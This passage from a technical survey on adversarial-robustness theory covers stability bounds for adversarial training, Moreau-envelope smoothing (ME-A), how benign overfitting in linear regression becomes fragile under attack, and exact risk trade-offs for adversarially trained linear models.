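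The guarantee requires many training steps to be informative. Suppose that H = C = 1, the attack is exact, and a network with almost no robust loss lies at distance 1 from the initialisation. A model that outputs zero for every image has a logistic loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, under any attack. With a million hidden units, 50,000 images and the best step size, the bound falls below 0.69 only after about 1,500 steps and reaches 0.1 after about 70,000. Each step attacks every training image, so 70,000 steps require 3.5 billion attacks, 350 times as many as in 200 ordinary epochs.

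In their best case, Zhang and colleagues get a robust risk of order 1/n, using n² steps and at least about n² hidden units. For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion.

A single pass over the data does far better. Zhang and colleagues also analyse stochastic training that uses a new example at every step, where no stability argument is needed. The excess robust risk over θ* is then at most

‖θ* − θ₀‖²/(α(T + 1)) + C²α/2 + ρ

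In the same example, 50,000 steps of size 1/√T give about 0.007, and about 50,000 hidden units suffice. As with convex losses, the result does not apply to the repeated passes over the training data during which robust overfitting occurs.

Zhang and colleagues present their analysis as going beyond the lazy regime, which matters because lazily trained two-layer ReLU networks remain easy to attack. A step of length about ‖x‖/√d along the input gradient is enough to flip the prediction. Their theorem allows the trained weights to move further than in the lazy regime, but its width condition restricts which θ* can make the bound small. If the term 2‖θ* − θ₀‖²/(αT) is at most 0.1, then the output of θ* differs by less than 0.025, on every allowed input, from a model that is linear in the weights around θ₀. The bound can therefore be small only if there is a robust network that is nearly linear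 in the weights around θ₀. A random start may have no such network nearby, so a good pre-trained start matters a great deal, as Zhang and colleagues stress.

### How the Moreau envelope smooths a kink

The remaining α√T term comes from kinks in the loss, and one way to remove it is to train on a smoother function. Let F(θ) be the average robust loss on the training set. Its Moreau envelope is

M(θ) = min over u of [F(u) + ‖u − θ‖²/(2μ)]

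where μ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. To evaluate M at θ, we look for a nearby point u with a lower loss and pay a penalty for the distance moved.

For F(θ) = |θ|, the best u is zero when θ is within μ of zero, which gives M(θ) = θ²/(2μ). Further out, the best u is a distance μ closer to zero than θ, and M(θ) = |θ| − μ/2. A parabola replaces the kink and joins smoothly onto two straight lines, so the slope rises steadily from −1 to 1 over an interval of length 2μ instead of jumping at zero. M still has its minimum at zero and is never more than μ/2 below |θ|.

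Suppose two runs are at 0.001 and −0.001. A gradient step of size 0.01 on |θ| moves them to −0.009 and 0.009, so their distance grows from 0.002 to 0.018. On the envelope with μ = 0.1, the slopes at the starting points are 0.01 and −0.01. With the same step size, the runs move to 0.0009 and −0.0009, so their distance shrinks to 0.0018.

In general the gradient of the envelope is (θ − u(θ))/μ, where u(θ) is the minimiser. If F is convex, the envelope is convex and smooth with constant 1/μ, so steps of size up to μ do not push two runs apart. Replacing one training example moves u(θ) by at most 2Lμ/n, because the quadratic penalty holds it in place. The gradient of the envelope therefore changes by at most 2L/n, and T steps give

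expected robust generalisation gap ≤ 2L²αT/n

This is the bound for ordinary training on a smooth convex loss. The attack no longer adds a term of its own.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this result for their two-layer networks, with constant step sizes and a distance of order CαT/n when u(θ) is exact. But smoothing does not improve their guarantee for the robust risk. It adds an error of up to C²μ to the loss, and the step size cannot exceed μ, so keeping the error small again requires small steps. With or without smoothing, their bound on the excess robust risk over a nearby robust network falls as 1/√T for up to about n² steps.

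### An inner and an outer loop

In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the envelope into a training method, as a follow-up to Xiao's 2022 analysis. Their algorithm, ME-A, keeps two copies of the weights, w and u. (The roles of the letters are reversed: w is now the nearby point with a lower loss, and u is the point at which the method evaluates the envelope.)

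1. The inner loop runs N steps of ordinary adversarial training on w, with an added pull of strength 1/μ towards u.
2. The outer step moves u part of the way towards the new w, by setting u to τu + (1 − τ)w, where τ = 1 − α/μ.
3. The next inner loop starts from the current w, and the final model is u.

The inner problem still has kinks, but if the loss is convex, the pull makes the inner problem strongly convex, so its solution depends little on any one example. A stability proof can use this strong convexity together with the smoothness of the outer problem.

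Xiao and colleagues extend the result to weakly convex losses, if the pull 1/μ exceeds the largest downward curvature l. With outer steps that shrink as 1/t, the generalisation gap is of order L²T^q/n for some q below 1, without the 2022 bound's ε term. They describe ME-A as the first uniformly stable algorithm for weakly convex losses with kinks. Zhang and colleagues object that shrinking outer steps may be impractical when μ is small, and their own version avoids them for two-layer networks.

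### The cost of smoothing

Each outer step needs the minimiser of the inner problem, and an approximate minimiser adds to the bound. If the inner loop ends at a distance e from the minimiser, the bound on the gap for convex losses becomes

L · (2L/n + 2e/μ) · Σαₜ

To keep the second part as small as the first, e must be of order μL/n. On a strongly convex loss with kinks, N steps of stochastic gradient descent reduce the error only as 1/√N, so the inner loop needs about n² steps. Plain gradient descent needs the same impractical number when its steps are small enough to make the kinks harmless.

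Xiao and colleagues nevertheless say that ME-A adds no computational overhead. Their theoretical basis is that ME-A and plain stochastic gradient descent both need on the order of n² steps. In practice, they suggest making each inner loop one epoch, so that the total number of steps is the same as in ordinary training. But that choice loses the guarantee. With L = μ = 1 and weights confined to a region of diameter 1, one epoch of 391 steps leaves an inner error of up to about 0.1. Over 200 epochs, with outer steps of 1/t, the term of the bound containing 1/n is about 0.0002, but the inner-error term is about 1.2. Zhang and colleagues say that smoothing takes more computation, since every outer step requires many gradient steps and each of those needs new adversarial examples.

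The envelope at least takes less computation and memory than an older method, Moreau–Yosida smoothing, which smooths the loss of each example separately. That method needs about n^4.5 steps for uniform stability and would have to store a separate network for every example or batch.

### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues report no experiments, so the evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues. In their first test, which involved no attack, they fitted a point to ten-dimensional Gaussian data under the non-smooth loss ‖w − z‖₁, using between 10 and 100,000 examples. As the data grew, the generalisation gap quickly shrank to zero with ME-A but did not shrink to zero with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

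They then trained networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust test accuracy began to fall at around epoch 100 with ordinary training, but did not fall with ME-A. The table gives the robust accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in per cent. The extra data are images with machine-generated labels.

| Training | Ordinary adversarial loss | TRADES loss |
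|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 50.80 | 51.91 |
| Plain, with extra data | 58.41 | 59.45 |
| ME-A | 51.66 | 55.23 |
| ME-A, with extra data | 59.14 | 62.76 |

ME-A adds about 3.3 points with TRADES but less than one point with the ordinary adversarial loss. Extra data add about 7.5 points in every case. Xiao and colleagues take these additive gains as support for their theory, in which ME-A removes the term in ε and more data shrink the term in 1/n. The results are consistent with the theory, but two terms that add up in an upper bound need not correspond to two separate causes in a real network. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge a gap between weak convexity and how deep networks are trained in practice.

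Their own ablations suggest that smoothing is not what helps. They varied the strength of the pull, 1/μ, from zero to 100,000 with the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy stayed between 62.4% and 63.9%, with no trend. With no pull at all, when ME-A reduces to stochastic weight averaging, it was 63.2%. The averaging weight τ, on the other hand, mattered a great deal:

| τ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.995 |
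|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 56.9 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |

At τ = 0 the method still solves the smoothed problem, but each update sets u to the latest w, and the results are similar to those of ordinary training. The benefit therefore seems to come from averaging the weights over time.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that their theory may explain why weight averaging works, since weight averaging is the limit of ME-A as the pull goes to zero. But their bound on the gap doesn't extend to that limit. With τ fixed, the outer step size α equals (1 − τ)μ, which goes to infinity as the pull 1/μ vanishes, and the bound grows with it. For a non-convex loss, the theorem doesn't apply in this limit because it requires a pull stronger than l.

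## Ordinary linear regression that fits noise harmlessly until it is attacked

The stability bounds concern models trained on attacked examples. The models in this case, except for one logistic regression, are trained on clean examples and attacked only afterwards. Their overfitting can be benign for the standard risk, but fitting the noise can require weights so large that a small attack ruins the predictions.

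### How a linear model hides noise

Suppose y = x·θ* plus noise of variance σ², with more weights than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit all the labels exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them, and gradient descent on the squared loss reaches it when it starts from zero.

The dataset has n = 1,000 Gaussian examples with label-noise variance 1. One feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1. A million other features each have variance 10⁻⁶ and are unrelated to the label. In each example, these small features form a vector of length about 1, because their variances add to 1. The vectors of two different examples are almost at right angles, with an inner product of about 0.001.

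The interpolator can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding that example's small-feature vector, multiplied by the noise, to the weights. This makes the prediction on that example match its noisy label and barely changes the predictions on the others. On a new input, each of the 1,000 added vectors shifts the prediction up or down by about 0.001, and the shifts typically sum to about 0.03. The square of this sum adds 0.001 to the standard risk. Estimating the main weight adds another 0.001, as it would in a regression on the main feature alone.

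The stored vectors do not cancel in the weights themselves. A thousand nearly perpendicular vectors with an average squared length of 1 give a squared weight norm of about 1,000, compared with 1 for the true weights. An ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.1 adds at least ε²‖θ̂‖², or about 10, to the risk, by the linear formula for the worst case. On new data with noisy labels, the robust risk is about 16 for the interpolator, 1.17 for the true weights, and 2 for a model that always predicts zero.

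Standard and adversarial risk differ so much because standard risk counts errors in each direction according to how much the data vary along it. Ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 0.001 along the part of the weights that stores the noise. The attacker moves an input by 0.1 in that direction, a hundred times as far.

Spreading the noise over more directions lowers the standard risk but not the norm. In the table, the total variance of the noise directions stays at 1 and only their number changes.

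| Noise directions | Standard risk added by the stored noise | Squared weight norm | Least the attack adds at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 1,110 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 1,010 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |

If the noise directions have total variance V, the squared norm of the stored noise is about nσ²/V. This agrees with a general result in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) that the length of the minimum-norm interpolator is at most the length of the true weights plus about σ√n divided by the typical length of an input's low-variance part. In the example, the bound is about 32.6 and the actual length is 31.6.

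A larger V makes the weights shorter but the inputs longer. If the attacker's budget is a tenth of √V, the attack adds at least about nσ²/100 whatever V is. That amount grows with n, so more data makes the interpolator more fragile.

### When the fit is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a minimum-norm interpolator has near-optimal standard risk. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the input along its principal directions. Two effective ranks measure how many low-variance directions remain after the first k:

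r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …)

If p directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal p. If a few directions dominate, both are much smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The first k* directions carry the signal that the model can learn, and the rest absorb the noise. Up to constants, the label noise then adds

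σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the standard risk. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights, and the second is the cost of the stored noise. Bartlett and colleagues prove an upper bound and a lower bound of this form, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. In the example, k* = 1 and R₁ is a million, so each term is 0.001.

To preserve the signal, r₀ must also be small compared with n. With the largest variance scaled to 1, r₀ is the total variance of the input. The low-variance directions act like a penalty on the weights, and when their total variance is too large, they fit part of the signal as well as the noise. If each of the million noise features had a variance of 0.001, their total variance would be 1,000, and the interpolator would halve the main weight, adding 0.25 to the standard risk.

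Overfitting is benign when r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero as n grows. This condition is hard to meet when the list of variances is fixed and infinite. If the variances fall as 1/(k^a · ln^b(k+1)), for example, overfitting is benign only when a = 1 and b > 1. The condition is much easier to meet when the dimension is finite and grows faster than n. Even variances that fall exponentially then allow benign overfitting, provided every direction also has a little extra variance and the total extra variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

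The proofs assume that the input is a linear transformation of independent components with light tails. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the features of a very wide neural network do not satisfy this assumption, so their theorem does not cover such networks directly.

### A robust target and a fragile fit

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show that the example is typical. They measure both risks against the true function x·θ* instead of the noisy label, and average over random signs of the true weights. For any linear model and an ℓ2 attack, the robust risk then lies between

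ε²‖θ̂‖² + standard risk and 2(ε²‖θ̂‖² + standard risk)

with ‖θ̂‖² averaged over the label noise and the signs. The question is therefore how long the weights become. Let V now be the total variance of the directions after the first k*. Hao and Zhang prove that the expected squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is at least a constant times nσ²/V.

Their first theorem assumes a version of the benign-overfitting condition and a noise variance much larger than V/n. Under these assumptions, the standard risk tends to zero as n grows, while the robust risk tends to infinity for every fixed ε above zero. The true function can still be robust, because its weight vector has a fixed norm.

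The noise condition is mild because V/n tends to zero under the definition of Bartlett and colleagues, so any fixed amount of label noise satisfies it. Every regression problem that is benign in their sense therefore becomes fragile under attack if the noise is fixed and the true weights have bounded length. In the example V/n is 0.001, so if the label noise also had a variance of only 0.001, the stored noise would have a squared norm of about 1 and the attack would do little damage.

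### What a ridge penalty can repair

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the average squared error, so the model no longer fits the noise exactly. In the example, λ = 0.03 reduces the squared weight norm from about 1,000 to about 2 and the excess standard risk from 0.0020 to 0.0018, so both the standard and adversarial risks are small.

Hao and Zhang's second theorem gives conditions under which ridge regression cannot do this so cheaply. The variances and the squared true weights must both decay slowly, so that no short list of directions captures the signal. The label noise must also be small enough not to drown the signal. For every λ > 0, they then prove that

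(standard risk of ridge) / (‖θ*‖² × standard risk of the interpolator) + (robust risk of ridge) / ε²

tends to infinity. The example violates the conditions because a single direction carries all the signal. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that keeping only the most important directions gives a robust and accurate model when the variances or the weights fall quickly. They object that choosing the cut-off requires knowledge of the variances.

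They also say the theorem shows that no ridge penalty makes both risks small, which is more than it proves. The theorem concerns the ratio of ridge's standard risk to the interpolator's, and the interpolator's standard risk tends to zero. Ridge's standard risk can therefore also tend to zero, only more slowly.

This happens in one of the paper's examples. The variances are 1/i for i up to e^(n^(3/4)), the squared weights are about 1/(i log³ i), and the noise variance is 1/log n. With λ = n^(−1/8), the paper's upper bound on the standard risk of ridge still tends to zero. The expected squared norm of the weights is at most ‖θ*‖² plus a term that vanishes. The robust risk therefore stays below about 2ε²‖θ*‖², at most twice the risk from an attack on the true function. The theorem rules out only a ridge penalty that both keeps the robust risk bounded and matches the rate at which the interpolator's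 standard risk falls.

### Two-layer networks in the lazy regime

Hao and Zhang extend their first theorem to a two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime, trained without attacks until it interpolates. The extension assumes that the input dimension d is much larger than n, the width is much larger than d², and the input variances have a long, slowly decaying tail. It also assumes that the network can represent the target function with weights within a fixed distance of their initial values. The standard risk again tends to zero and the robust risk to infinity.

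The network behaves much like the linear model here. Its kernel matrix, which holds the similarity of each pair of training inputs, is close to the sum of a constant, a multiple of the ordinary inner products and a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity term acts like a ridge penalty, but it is too weak to keep the input gradient bounded. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, object that the assumptions on the true function effectively reduce the network to a linear model. The conditions also exclude CIFAR-10, which has far more training images than input dimensions. The outlined proof equates the effect of an attack with ε times the length of the input gradient, which is accurate only for small attacks.

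### Harm without label noise

If the labels contain no noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs. Its norm never exceeds theirs, so its robust risk cannot diverge. Hao and Zhang conclude that the fragility comes from fitting noise.

Interpolation can still be a poor choice. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs that have variance 1 in every direction, as d and n grow in a fixed ratio. The standard risk stays well above zero, so this setting is not benign. They allow only perturbations at right angles to the true weights, so an attack never changes the correct answer.

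Let R be the standard risk of a model and P the squared length of the part of its weights that is perpendicular to θ*. The attacker can shift the prediction by up to ε√P, and the robust risk is

R + ε²P + √(8ε²PR/π)

For ridge regression with any λ, Donhauser and colleagues derive exact limits for R and P, and simulations with n = 1,000 match them closely. With four times as many dimensions as examples, ε = 0.4 and true weights of length 1, their formulas give:

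| Model | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge with λ = 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The interpolator has the lowest standard risk, but under attack it does worse than a model that ignores its input. Ridge regression shrinks the perpendicular part of the weights faster than it worsens the fit along θ*. Standard risk counts both errors equally, so without noise the best penalty is zero. An attack acts only on the perpendicular part, so giving up some accuracy along θ* reduces the risk under attack. The reduction is only about 6% here, whereas label noise causes divergence.

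Of the models in this case, only the logistic regression of Donhauser and colleagues trains on attacked examples. The labels are again noiseless and depend only on the sign of the first feature. Training uses an ℓ∞ attack and a ridge penalty. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the model approaches the classifier that separates the attacked training data with the largest margin. Gradient descent without a penalty tends towards the same classifier.

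With eight times as many features as examples, further reducing the penalty after the model had reached 100% robust training accuracy substantially increased both robust and standard test error. Stopping gradient descent early prevented the same rise, so in this case the pattern resembles the robust overfitting of deep networks.

An attack on the first feature can push an example across the true boundary, which amounts to label noise. At ε = 0.1 this affects about 8% of the training examples. To rule this out as the cause of the rise in robust error, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with perturbations that cannot cross the boundary, and robust error still rose. They also derived the limits of both errors for budgets that shrink as 1/√d. Finding these limits requires solving an optimisation problem numerically, so they inferred the advantage of a penalty from the computed curves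 and did not prove it.

The proposed explanation is that a penalty favours sparser weights. An ℓ∞ attack is most effective when the weights are spread over many features, and the true classifier uses only one. Without a penalty, training pushes up the margin of every example, which the model can achieve only by using many irrelevant features. In the simulations, robust error rises and falls with the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm of the weights. Flipping enough training labels even lowered the robust error of the unpenalised model, because the model could no longer separate the data, but the best ridge penalty still gave a lower robust error.

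The evidence for early stopping is weaker than the evidence for ridge. For linear regression, Donhauser and colleagues rely on the known similarity between stopping early and adding a ridge penalty. For robust logistic regression, they ran simulations but left a proof to future work. They also trained small networks to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart in a cleaned version of MNIST, and the networks stopped early had higher robust accuracy than those trained to convergence.

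### Interpolators of every kind

These results cover particular interpolators, but other linear ones would offer little improvement against an ℓ2 attack because the minimum-norm interpolator already has the shortest weight vector. In the example, the attack would also add at least 10 to the error of any other linear interpolator. A non-linear interpolator might be less vulnerable, since it could fit the data in many other ways.

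In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove a limit that applies to all interpolators. The inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube with a density bounded above and below, the true function is smooth, and the labels carry Gaussian noise. Without an attack, interpolation is harmless in this setting because some interpolators reach the best possible rate, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where s measures the smoothness of the true function.

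An attack raises the risk of every interpolator because the model's output at each training point equals a noisy label. If a training point lies within ε of a new input, the attacker can move the input there, and the model will output that noisy label. The number of training points within reach is of order nε^d. When this number is small, the noise adds about nε^d to the robust risk. When it is of order 1 or larger, the robust risk no longer tends to zero. Once it exceeds a constant times log n, the robust risk grows like log(nε^d), so more data makes every interpolator worse.

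A model that fits each label only to within a constant times √(log n) avoids the extra error. Peng and Yang also show that their bound is the best possible by taking a good non-interpolating estimator and changing it only at, or very close to, the training points.

In the simulations, inputs lie between −2 and 2 and the label noise has variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error for one of three test functions, with 80 training points. An attack of size 0.05 can reach two training points on average.

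| Estimator | No attack | Attack of size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, forced to within 0.9 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, forced to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial that interpolates exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

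For another test function and an attack of size 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points lowered the error of the non-interpolating estimator from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the error of the exactly interpolating local polynomial from 1.233 to 2.246.

Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers, without attacks, on 300 cars to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median standard error rose from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under an attack of size 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The increase was smaller when the network used all the available features, as the theory predicts for a higher dimension, but the added features also carried more information.

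### Early-stopped and fully trained wide networks

Hou and colleagues analyse deep ReLU networks in the lazy regime, also trained on clean data, but with fixed input dimension d and without the near-linearity of Hao and Zhang's case. If gradient descent stops when the accumulated step size is of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), the network reaches the best possible rate under attack, which for s ≥ 1 is of order ε² + n^(−2s/(2s+d)). If training continues until the network interpolates, the robust risk is at least of order log(nε^d), so it diverges whenever the number of training points within the attacker's reach grows.

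The same lower bound holds at any time beyond n^(6/d+1). If constants are ignored, then for d = 5, s = 3 and n = 400 training should stop at a time of about 26, but the lower bound applies only after about 530,000. The theory gives no rate for times in between. In experiments with the exact lazy-regime formula, the robust risk fell and then rose on one-dimensional data, five-dimensional data and a diabetes dataset with ten features. In the higher dimensions it levelled off instead of growing sharply.

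Adding a very narrow spike to the network's kernel produces an interpolator whose standard risk tends to zero even in a fixed dimension. Hou and colleagues prove that its robust risk still diverges, at the same logarithmic rate.

### High dimension leaves a way out

The 2026 results show that, for noisy regression in a low, fixed dimension, every function that fits the noise is fragile once an attacker's perturbations can reach the training points. Peng and Yang go further and conclude that networks that nearly interpolate their training data cannot be robust.

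That conclusion depends strongly on the dimension. With n = 50,000 examples in the unit cube and a budget of ε = 8/255, nε^d is about 1.5 for d = 3 and 0.05 for d = 4. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it is smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the damage from interpolation. Real images don't fill the cube evenly, so this figure doesn't estimate how close two photographs are.

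A robust interpolator does exist in the linear example. One is the ridge model with λ = 0.03 plus a spike at each training input. Each spike is just high enough to match the noisy label and falls to zero at a distance of 1. This function fits all 1,000 labels exactly. New inputs lie at a distance of at least about 1.4 from every training input, because their small-feature vectors are almost perpendicular, so an attack with ε = 0.1 cannot move a new input onto a spike. The excess robust risk is therefore that of the ridge model, about 0.03, compared with about 10 for the minimum-norm interpolator.

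## Adversarially trained linear models when dimension grows with sample size

Training a linear model on attacked examples makes the loss depend directly on the size of the model's weights. If the inputs are Gaussian and the number of examples n and the input dimension d are both large, we can then calculate the standard and robust risks exactly, whereas stability theory gives only upper bounds.

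### The proportional limit

In the proportional limit, n and d both grow without bound while their ratio n/d stays fixed. The number of examples per weight therefore stays constant, so the noise does not average out as n grows, as it does in classical statistics, where d is fixed. For least squares with n > d, Gaussian inputs of variance 1 in every direction and label noise of variance σ², the noise adds σ²d/(n − d) to the standard risk. With two examples per weight, this equals σ² regardless of the size of the dataset.

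When the dimension d is large, the length of the trained weights and their distance from the true weights hardly vary between random training sets. The standard and adversarial risks depend on the weights only through these two numbers, so finding their limits gives exact formulas for the limiting risks. A stability bound instead allows for the worst case at every training step, so it becomes looser as training continues. With exact formulas we can tell which of two methods has the lower risk, which we can't do by comparing upper bounds.

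### The best trade-off a linear model can reach

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out these limits for squared loss and ℓ2 attacks. The label is x·θ* plus noise of variance σ², and the true weights θ* have length V. For any weights θ, the residual on a new example is Gaussian, with a variance equal to the standard risk S. Its average size is √(2S/π), so the linear formula for the worst case gives

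S = σ² + ‖θ − θ*‖²

robust risk = S + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖√S

Javanmard and colleagues find the best trade-off between the two risks by minimising weighted sums of them. The solution is always θ*/(1 + γ) for some γ ≥ 0, so the best linear models use the true weights, scaled down.

One of the paper's plots uses σ = V = 1 and an attack of ε = 0.5. With 1,000 dimensions, a typical input has length 32, so this attack moves it by about 1.6% of its length. The true weights have a standard risk of 1.00 and a robust risk of 2.05. At the other end of the trade-off curve, weights about 52% as long have a standard risk of 1.23 and a robust risk of 1.76. A model that always predicts zero has a standard and robust risk of 2.00, so under attack the true weights do slightly worse than ignoring the input.

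This trade-off would remain even with unlimited data, because the curve is calculated with θ* known exactly. Javanmard and colleagues describe it as a limit on any algorithm, but their derivation covers only linear predictors. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) extends the analysis to general attack norms and input covariances. For each attack strength, it gives a level of standard risk above which accuracy and robustness no longer conflict, which is 1.23 in the plotted case.

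### Predicting what adversarial training attains

With finite data, adversarial training minimises the average of (|rᵢ| + ε‖θ‖)², where rᵢ is the residual on example i. The random n × d data matrix X sits inside n absolute values, which makes the minimiser hard to analyse directly. Javanmard and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps:

1. They treat each residual as a separate variable and tie it to the weights with a multiplier uᵢ. Up to scaling, X then appears only in the term u·Xe, where e = θ − θ* is the error in the weights.
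2. They replace that term by ‖e‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·e, where g and h are random vectors with n and d independent Gaussian entries. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which extends an older inequality by Gordon, guarantees that in the limit the simpler problem predicts the length of the original solution.
3. They optimise over the directions of u and e by hand. This leaves a min-max problem in five numbers, which a computer solves quickly.

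An equivalent set of equations is easier to interpret. Let N be the length of the trained weights. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero shows that the same weights minimise the average of r²/2 + εN|r| plus a ridge penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖², with N held fixed and

μ = ε² + ε · (average |r|)/N

Adversarial training is therefore a form of ridge regression whose penalty depends on how well the model fits. Now let r₀ be the residual that an example would have if training had left it out. Training on the example changes the residual to

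r = sign(r₀) · max(|r₀| − κεN, 0)/(1 + κ)

where κ measures how strongly one example influences its own prediction. If |r₀| is below κεN, the model fits the example exactly. With ψ = (r₀ − r)/κ, and ζ for the average slope of ψ as a function of r₀, the unknowns satisfy

κ = (d/n)/(ζ + μ)

S = σ² + (μ²V² + (d/n)E[ψ²])/(ζ + μ)²

N² = (ζ²V² + (d/n)E[ψ²])/(ζ + μ)²

In the equation for S, μ²V² comes from shrinking the true weights, and the term with d/n comes from learning from a finite noisy sample. As n/d grows, the second term disappears and the trained weights become a shrunken copy of θ*. Javanmard and colleagues prove that in this limit adversarial training reaches any point on the best trade-off curve, given a suitable training budget.

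Solving the equations for σ = V = 1 gives the following risks. The attack budget is 0.5, both in adversarial training and when testing the two models.

| n/d | Ordinary: standard risk | Ordinary: robust risk | Adversarial: standard risk | Adversarial: robust risk | Adversarial: robust training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 4.42 | 2.41 | 4.21 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 1.42 | 2.31 | 1.35 |
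| 10 | 1.11 | 2.28 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 1.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The robust generalisation gap, given exactly by the last two columns, falls from 3.84 at n/d = 0.5 to 0.96 at n/d = 2 and 0.16 at n/d = 10. At n/d = 0.5, the model still fits about 87% of the training labels exactly, including their noise, and adversarial training barely improves on the minimum-norm interpolator.

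Adversarial training lowers the standard risk when data are scarce and raises it when they are plentiful. In the plots of Javanmard and colleagues, when n/d is below 1, the standard risk falls as the training budget rises from zero to a moderate value. At n/d = 10, the risk barely changes at first and then rises rapidly. Adversarial training shrinks the weights, which reduces the damage from fitted noise, a large problem in small samples, but also discards signal.

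The best training budget can differ from the test budget. At n/d = 2, training with a budget of about 1 lowers the robust risk at ε = 0.5 from 2.31 to about 1.97. This is close to the lowest risk any training budget gives at this sample size, but only slightly lower than the risk of always predicting zero.

Javanmard and colleagues also plot the standard risk against d/n. Without an attack, it follows a double-descent curve, peaking at n = d, where the model can first fit every label, and falling again as d grows further. Training with a larger ε moves the peak to higher d/n, because the model needs more spare dimensions to fit the noise. The standard risk is still lowest where there are more examples than weights.

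### A training budget that is too small changes nothing

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with standard penalties on the weights. Its results hold for a given dataset, without any limit or Gaussian assumption. If d > n and the data allow an exact fit, there is a threshold ε̄ such that adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator whenever 0 < ε ≤ ε̄. For an ℓ∞ attack, this is the interpolator with the smallest ‖θ‖₁. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) had already reported the threshold from experiments and derived budgets guaranteed to be below it. The 2023 paper gives the threshold's exact value and shows that the interpolator is not a solution above it.

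A single example shows why the threshold exists. Let x have length 1, let y = 1, and let the model be bx for some number b. The robust loss is the square of |1 − b| + ε|b|. As b rises from 0 to 1, the first term falls at rate 1 and the second grows at rate ε. The loss is therefore smallest at b = 1 for any ε below 1, and at b = 0 for any ε above 1. Ridge regression with penalty λ instead gives b = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches 1 only as λ goes to zero.

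With n examples, the interpolator sits at a kink of every robust loss. Each kink can withstand a limited pull towards smaller weights, and the pull grows with ε. For ℓ2 attacks, the pull on example i is proportional to the i-th entry of α̂ = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y/‖θ̂‖, where θ̂ is the interpolator. The first kink gives way when nε|α̂ᵢ| reaches 1, so

ε̄ = 1/(n · maxᵢ |α̂ᵢ|)

Training with too small a budget therefore gives the model that ordinary gradient descent from zero would have found, with the same fragility. The dataset of the previous section, with 1,000 examples, one useful feature and a million tiny ones, shows how sharp the change can be. There α̂ᵢ is close to the noise in label i divided by 31.6, the length of the interpolator. The largest of 1,000 noise values is about 3.4, so ε̄ is about 0.009. Solving the training problem approximately at larger budgets gives:

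| Training budget | Squared weight norm | Robust risk at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.009 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 920 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.18 |

Below the threshold, the model is not robust on new data, even to the attack it trained on. At ε = 0.009, its robust loss on the training set is only 0.08, but its robust risk is about 1.5, compared with 1.01 for the true weights. Just above the threshold, the model does not fit the examples with the largest noise but still fits most of the others. It improves substantially only somewhere between ε = 0.02 and 0.05.

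In synthetic data with 60 examples, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ε̄ rises with the number of features. They expect the interpolator to become more robust as a result, and they support this with the bound

√(robust risk) − √(standard risk) ≤ (ε_test/ε̄) · √(robust training loss at ε̄)

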